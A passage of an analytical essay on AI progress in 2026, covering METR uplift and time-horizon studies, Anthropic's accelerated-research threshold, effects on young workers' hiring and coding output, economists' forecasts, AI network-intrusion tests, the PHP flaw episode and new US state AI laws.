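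Evidence from ordinary software work is less favourable. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 until 1 July, and most affected developers went back to Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that developers had almost as much code accepted into their projects without Fable 5 as with it. Five other model upgrades in 2026 did not reliably increase the amount of accepted code either, although first adopting a coding agent made a large difference.

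Both results can be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the gap METR measured. How much code is accepted also depends on the people who decide what to build and review the changes, and a better model may not speed them up. Since AI research has similar steps, a 1.8-fold gain on one task could mean a much smaller gain for a whole laboratory.

### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

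The simplest problem with self-reports is that people have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. METR's first trial found those guesses quite unreliable. A few enthusiasts can also raise the average. In a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong, the median power user at Anthropic reported an uplift of 2, while the mean was over 3. The thread's author suspected the numbers were inflated.

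In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence that its models posed little risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. The October figure of a 12-fold uplift has even weaker support, because it comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

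Even accurate answers could mislead, because people may spend the time they save on less valuable work. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for the productivity of a whole researcher, though others at METR disagree with the result. In the model that METR (2026) published, a researcher divides time between coding and everything else. If coding becomes *g* times as fast and took up a share *β* of the time before AI, the uplift *U* is

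*U* = [*β g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1)),

where *σ* measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. As *σ* approaches 1, this simplifies to *U* = *g*^*β*, and researchers keep dividing their time as before, so eight times as much code means that *g* is 8. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the uplift is about 2.8. If it took a third, as in Narayanan's estimate for software engineers, the uplift is exactly 2.

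So eight times the code gives an uplift of 2, which is far less than eightfold but still large. The uplift would be smaller if the extra code were less useful. One commenter said that AI lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. If the extra code were worth only as much as a fourfold increase in good code, the uplift would fall to about 1.6.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

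Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa writes that the central estimate there was a speedup just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators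 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

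The policy allows this, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. Anthropic knows more than anyone about its next models, but its announcement does not confirm that AI has already doubled the pace of progress. METR's figure doesn't confirm it either, because METR compared progress with a 19-month period that may include a slow stretch, rather than with the fastest sustained rate, as the policy requires.

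### Signs that the loop is strengthening or stalling

Over the next year, the clearest sign would be a further change in the pace. With an old pace of 15 points a year, the possibilities look like this:

| What happened in the past year | Gain in the past year | Gain in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 28.5 | about 15 |
| A lasting change of pace | 28.5 | about 28.5 |
| A loop that is still strengthening | 28.5 | well over 28.5 |

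Other leading developers use AI in their research too, so whether their models' progress sped up would also matter. If AI is the main cause, the figure for all developers should climb above 1.4 as they automate more of their work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish three measurements that would help to identify the cause: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In September, Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's figure for the first measurement in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If AI's share of research rises to 50% or 60% and progress does not speed up, something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, is probably holding research back. The division of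 computing power matters because a company could also speed up research by moving chips away from serving customers.

Researchers can test more directly whether AI research still needs people. In September, METR thought Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). Early results in Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* also indicated that AI could not yet do this. As long as people are needed, the time they take to choose and interpret experiments limits how fast AI research can go.

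Revenue is a less reliable sign. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Better evidence of acceleration would be Anthropic still growing tenfold a year after it came to earn most of the revenue.

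A constant pace would be the hardest result to interpret. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI has to help more every month to keep progress at twice the old rate. So if the index rose by another 28.5 points, AI's contribution might still be growing quickly, but only fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

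## Whether skill at checkable tasks extends to judgement and physical work

The near-human stage lasts as long as AI has at least one important weakness. AI's most impressive results in the autumn of 2026 were mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but few jobs produce work that can be checked this way. If skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work, even after a delay, the stage could end soon after AI masters research. Otherwise, AI could prove theorems for years while people still make most important decisions and do most physical work.

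### Why AI learns fastest where a computer can mark the answer

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, which requires a way to score each attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use where success is slow to confirm or ill-defined, and both are true of choosing a new research direction.

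Slow marking increases the time it takes to find each success an AI can learn from. Suppose an AI solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If a computer marks each attempt in one second, the AI gets a success to learn from about every 17 minutes. If an expert needs an hour to mark each attempt, each success takes 1,000 hours of the expert's time, or half a working year.

When success is ill-defined, the marker makes mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort training. Suppose 1% of an AI's answers are right, and the marker passes all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the answers that pass are then right, so training mostly rewards wrong answers. A program that checks formal proofs makes practically no such mistakes, while an investor reading business plans makes many. Checking ordinary software is somewhere in between. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and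 Qiu, 2026) mentions a physicist supervising an AI coding agent who found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests.

The proofs of autumn 2026 came from nearly ideal conditions. Mathematicians had stated the problems precisely long ago, and AI agents could make a huge number of attempts without waiting for anyone to judge them. Researchers who pick a direction for a laboratory may wait a year for results, and even then they won't know what the other directions would have produced. Patel's argument that AI research will go the way of mathematics therefore depends on how much of that research has a quick and trustworthy measure of success.

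### METR's harder tasks

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November 2026. METR says its previous set of 228 tasks was too easy for the best models, since only 31 took people eight hours or longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. For the older tasks, METR had recruited software engineers, timed about four attempts at each task and averaged the times of the successful ones. Paying several people to spend weeks on the same task would cost far more, so the longer a task is, the more likely its official length is to depend on someone's estimate.

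On tasks that a computer can mark, time horizons kept doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Malo and colleagues calculated a slightly longer doubling time, about 129 days, from METR's data since 2023.

The results were worse on two tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true only if a design can clear the bar without METR considering it useful. The models have improved, but two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a growth rate.

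In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has no answer key, so the standard has to come from human judgement, and an AI that disagreed with people for good reasons could lose marks. The result still matters outside philosophy, because an AI that could grade arguments as well as a careful person could also grade other AIs' work on tasks that no computer program can check. Companies could then use reinforcement learning to train AIs for much more of what people do.

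Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the slow-spread view, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

### What a time horizon assumes

METR's measure is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggested that this is because AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If its error rate halves, it has the same chance of completing 138.

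METR's formula makes the assumption exact. If *p* is the probability that an AI completes a task that takes a person a time *t*, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *α* is higher for more capable AIs and *β* is how much each doubling of length hurts. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(*α*/*β*). The formula treats every doubling as equally hard, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big an achievement as going from 30 minutes to five hours.

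Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI does not rise in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. The two statisticians, at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ *t* in METR's formula with a flexible curve shaped by the data. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks are therefore hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, so an AI's horizon can jump from 3 minutes to 30 after only a modest improvement. The curve also predicted results that were not used to fit it better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they tried.

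This criticism weakens METR's chart less than it might seem to. The flat stretch mostly affects AIs from around the time of GPT-4, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes or hours, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons. So the chart seems to be a good record of ability at software tasks, even where the units are misleading.

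The human times also contain errors. METR could not get a valid time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that such errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

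METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Suppose the recorded horizon grew from one hour to eight, but typical engineers would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. The horizon would then have doubled four times instead of three, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows.

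A more basic problem with long tasks is that the relationship between length and difficulty may change beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest of METR's older tasks. Suppose that each doubling of task length up to 30 hours has added one point of difficulty, and that an AI with a 30-hour horizon gains three points of ability a year. The table shows the AI's horizon a year later.

| Difficulty that each doubling adds beyond 30 hours | Time horizon a year later |
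|---|---|
| One-third of a point | About 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years |
| One point | 240 hours |
| Three points | 60 hours |

The AI improves by the same amount in every row. A sudden jump in time horizons might therefore mean only that month-long software projects are not much harder for AI than day-long ones. This could well be true if long projects are mostly short tasks in a row and the AI can notice and repair its own mistakes.

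Outside software, the time a task takes a person may hardly predict how difficult it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own work on video understanding, which found only a low correlation between human time and AI success, and to a 2026 study that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A manager may take an hour to decide which of two projects to cancel, but an AI's ability to do hour-long programming tasks is little reason to trust it with that decision.

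### What happened on OpenAI's own work

AI's performance on tasks that people need done is a better guide to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished, without human help, the research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

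The improvement is large, but better AI may not explain all of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they had learned which tasks to keep for themselves, the success rate would have risen even with the same AI, but if they had started assigning harder tasks, the figures would understate the progress.

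Success also varied greatly by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The gap doesn't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgement, because a computer can measure quite well whether serving code runs and how fast, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgement. The serving tasks may have been longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

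Naam (2026) uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Naam estimated the models' 80% time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33 times as long as the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. The estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

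The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. METR's figure for Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months would raise it to only about 6.4 hours by September. But even 6.4 hours is 32 times as long as 12 minutes, so Naam is right that the gap is very large.

Whether it is growing depends on the success rate. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into rough time horizons, if we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

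| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real research tasks that agents complete 35% of the time has followed almost the same trend as on METR's tasks, but the length they complete 80% of the time has barely grown. The bottom row is the least reliable, because it applies the formula to tasks much shorter than any in OpenAI's table, but its estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones.

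One objection to Naam's comparison is that some of those failures may not be the AI's fault, because real work includes impossible tasks. If 15% of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible as described, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An 80% horizon on real work would then be very short even for an excellent AI, and a person's might be too. OpenAI could settle this by having its own researchers attempt a sample of the same tasks and scoring their work in the same way.

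### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call AI models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that are simple for most people. People can work around these failures more easily when an AI always fails at the same tasks than when it fails unpredictably, so Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

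Even rare errors add up if they are random. An AI with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, independent of its other tries, would get it right five times in a row only about 86% of the time.

On METR's software tasks, AIs mostly fail in a more predictable way. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs by the same AI on the same task. If every run were independent, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours can therefore do some two-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance at each. A company could learn which software tasks to delegate.

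### Physical work

Physical tasks are often easy to check. A camera can show whether a cup is on the shelf. But each attempt is slow and may break something. If a robot needs five minutes to unload a dishwasher, 1,000 attempts take three and a half days of continuous work, and somebody has to reload the dishwasher each time.

Simulation makes attempts faster and cheaper, although a skill learned in simulation may not transfer to real objects. If a general-purpose language model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts to control a simulated robot, that would be quite good evidence that its skills extend beyond the tasks where AI is strongest. But a warehouse could not use a robot that failed at four tasks in ten, and a real robot would also have to cope with worn motors and slippery floors.

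It is also unclear how to measure progress in robotics. Nguyen and Fithian warn that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for physical tasks. An adult can tie a shoelace in a few seconds, but we can't infer from that how hard it is for a robot, so forecasters cannot simply extend METR's trend to physical work. The AI Futures Project's milestone for the end of the near-human stage excludes physical work, so a lack of good robots would delay full automation without prolonging that stage.

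### Late on the same curve, or in need of a new method

These results could mean that AI is improving at judgement about as fast as at mathematics, but from a lower starting point. As evidence for this, success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and AI-designed tests went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. Forecasting also requires judgement, and the answers can take months to arrive, yet AI has probably drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench. However, developers can train AI on thousands of past forecasting questions whose answers are now known, and no such archive exists for work like advising on a merger.

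On the other reading, the remaining weaknesses need a new training method, because reinforcement learning cannot work without a reliable way to score the work. This fits the 80% horizon on real research tasks, which has barely changed. The faster progress that Epoch AI found was also mostly in programming and mathematics.

Rates of improvement are difficult to compare directly because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI ability has equal units. If a model gains 10 points on a mathematics test and 5 on a test of judgement, the scores don't show which ability improved more.

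Comparing dates avoids much of this problem. Suppose AI reaches a certain standard on checkable tasks, and later reaches a comparable standard on tasks of the same length that need judgement. The lag is measured in months, so it doesn't depend on the units used for ability. As the standard rises, the lag should stay about the same if judgement follows the same curve later, but keep growing if judgement needs a new method.

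Naam's 33-fold gap gives a rough idea of the present lag. At 3.6 months per doubling, 33-fold growth takes about 18 months, so AI's progress on real research tasks would be about a year and a half behind its progress on METR's tasks. If the lag is constant, the gap should still be about 33-fold a year from now, and the near-human stage would last only about 18 months longer than it takes AI to master checkable work. If AI made no progress on real tasks during that year, the gap would grow to about 330-fold and the lag to 30 months. A lag that kept growing would give no reason to expect an end date for the near-human stage.

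OpenAI's present figures cannot answer the question because its researchers keep changing what they delegate. A fairer test would give each new model the same sample of real tasks, including some that require judgement, for a year or two. The testers would keep the tasks secret from the companies that train the models, and experts would mark the results without knowing which model or person had produced them. The testers would also need to know whether a company had changed how it trains its models. If the lag stopped growing only after such a change, the second reading would have been correct, and AI companies would have found the missing method.

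The two readings may also be right about different weaknesses. In OpenAI's figures, agents seem to be catching up on longer research tasks, while the failures on short tasks look more persistent. METR's work on test design is the closest thing so far to a repeated measurement of judgement. It will provide good evidence for the first reading if METR's researchers are using AI-designed tests by late 2027, and for the second if the best designs are still borderline while time horizons have grown another tenfold.

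## How far near-human AI has changed work, security and government

The AI of late 2026 already does a good deal of skilled work, so planners can check whether institutions have stayed the same, as the baseline assumes. Most workplaces and laws look much as they did. But employers are hiring fewer young people for the jobs AI does best, and in tests AI can break into a well-protected company network for less than $200.

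### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Studies of this kind score each occupation for its exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and then look for a correlation between exposure and employment (Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market*).

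Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% is a relative gap between two groups, not the share of those jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest, so the ratio of the first group to the second fell by about 19% (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Some of that growth may have come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If each group started with 100 workers and ten moved from the exposed group to the other, the gap would be 18% (90 against 110) with no change in total employment.

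Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so a company could end up with far fewer employees in this age group without dismissing anyone.

The pattern fits what AI is good at. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations, or account for interest rates and remote work.

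In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) nevertheless say these patterns are descriptive and do not estimate AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's sample than in national surveys. Some of it opened before many people used generative AI. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on how they set up the analysis.

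*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that two economists, Humlum and Vestergaard, found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, the firms that use it should have cut the most. AI could still be the cause if employers stopped hiring because they expected it to do the work later, or if staff used it without the company's involvement, but both explanations need their own evidence.

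The French results resemble the American ones. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It also reports that fewer contracts were ending, and that firms that said they used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. But a comparison between firms can hide an effect. If AI reduced employment by 3% at firms that would otherwise have grown 3% more than the rest, the researchers would find no difference.

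A November study by Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a common cause, such as a weak economy, although AI could still have made the fall somewhat larger in exposed jobs. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since late 2022 in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

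The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen for people in highly exposed occupations relative to others. Those out of work had more trouble finding new jobs, but workers were not losing jobs more often. The bank's comparison starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can hardly explain all of the change.

There is fairly good evidence that young people in the United States and France are finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is much weaker.

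### Where the extra code went

AI is unusually good at programming, so its effect on output should show up there early. One company ordered its developers to double their output with AI, and by its own measure they did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers there and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The average rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. New staff do not explain the rise, since the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output slightly more than the average. The share of changes the company later reversed did not go up.

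The company's spending on the AI tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending on the tool per pull request rose roughly 12-fold, to about $19. That is still little compared with a developer's salary, but the figure excludes other AI tools and the time colleagues spend on reviews. The company also judged its staff by the number of pull requests they completed, which a developer can raise by splitting one change into two.

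*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effect of AI on programming through to finished software. It combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI, and compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete code as the programmer types. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. Yet according to MIT Sloan, this extra activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

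IT Brew reports that developers working alongside AI agents produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases. If all of those lines ended up in pull requests, the average request became about five times as long, which gave reviewers more code to check in each one.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to steps that people still do, which hold back the rest of the chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low enough that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work. To see what this implies, let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of human work on everything else, with both equal to 1 before AI. If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification, output is

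*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. A 180% increase in coding raises *C* to 2.8 and output by 24%, which is close to the 30% rise in releases. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. But if people also got through 50% more of the other work, output would be 80% higher than before AI. A company with plenty of code therefore gains more from faster reviews and decisions than from a better coding model.

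The gain shrank again after release. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. A doubling of pull requests at one company is therefore poor evidence that customers are getting twice as much. Flat usage does not prove that the extra software was worthless, however, because people have limited time for apps and these figures exclude software that companies write for themselves.

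Many companies outside the software industry have adopted AI without noticing a benefit. Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees between February and April. Two-thirds used generative AI, including some that were only experimenting with it. Of those users, 31% had already seen productivity gains, or about one in five of all firms surveyed.

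### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal without changing the economy much by 2030. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. Yet the median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical medium-term forecasts by governments and businesses.

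The economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. At 7% a year, output doubles in about ten years, whereas Christiano's gradual takeoff has world output doubling in four. In the same rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

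The Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in the survey, summarises the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations and data centres take years to build. Some economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because no country has ever had a cheap substitute for most skilled labour.

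Faster AI progress would not have changed these forecasts much. If we treat the medians as averages, growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall implies about 2.3% in the other scenarios. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then forecast 2.9%. Karger and colleagues similarly found that experts disagree about AI's long-run economic effects mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. The survey closed before most of the AI results of 2026, but those results concern AI's abilities, so they don't resolve the larger disagreement about what such AI would do to an economy.

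Economic models differ even more widely. Karger and colleagues cite two. In Acemoglu's, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. In Korinek's, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Acemoglu models the AI that companies might realistically adopt soon, while Korinek models an economy in which AI can replace most workers. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether, and how soon, AI reaches that point.

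The economists also seem to expect little from government. Their favourite policy was retraining for workers in jobs at high risk of automation, which 72% of them supported, but they gave it a 10% chance of happening.

### Alexander's ten-year gap

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects a "diffusion gap" of about ten years between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and Alexander shortens that to ten because AI has spread faster than computers did at the same stage. He also gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years.

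A three-year gap depends on AI organising its own adoption. A company that wanted computers had to hire technicians and security experts, but an AI that can do most knowledge work could do those jobs itself, starting the day after the company signed a contract. Alexander thinks regulation is the main reason the gap might be long, and he attributes to it almost all of the chance that the gap lasts more than ten years.

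The slow effects of AI in 2026 are not evidence against a three-year gap, because the gap has not begun. Today's AI cannot do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and is still unreliable at some of the technical work that adoption involves. Even at OpenAI, agents usually failed to write the code that serves models to users. The software studies suggest another obstacle: work is delayed while people review it and decide what to release. A company may want people to keep doing this even after AI could take over, if only to have someone to hold responsible.

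Alexander also gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields. So in most of Alexander's scenarios, superhuman AI exists before companies have finished adopting human-level AI. Anyone who waited for mass automation as a sign that the near-human stage was ending would notice too late.

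### Security

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

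The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company's security staff might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Still, within eight months of the April result, AI could beat more than just weakly defended networks.

In October, AI's effect on security was tested outside the laboratory. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers used OpenAI and Google models in audits that found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the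 BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

In this case AI helped the defenders first. The usual routine more or less worked: researchers reported the flaw privately, and developers fixed it before most attackers knew about it. But this routine depends on attackers being slow. If most websites install a fix within two weeks, attackers who need a month to exploit the flaw will find few targets left. They would find plenty if AI cut that month to two days. AI can speed up attackers in this way without making website owners any quicker, unless the owners let AI install the fixes too.

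### Laws and talks

American states have started to regulate the largest AI developers, mostly by requiring them to disclose information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
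| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. The Illinois audits are a larger change, because someone outside the company will check its work. But the audits begin about a year and a half after Illinois enacted the law in July 2026. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 30-fold in that time.

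The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have settled little. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

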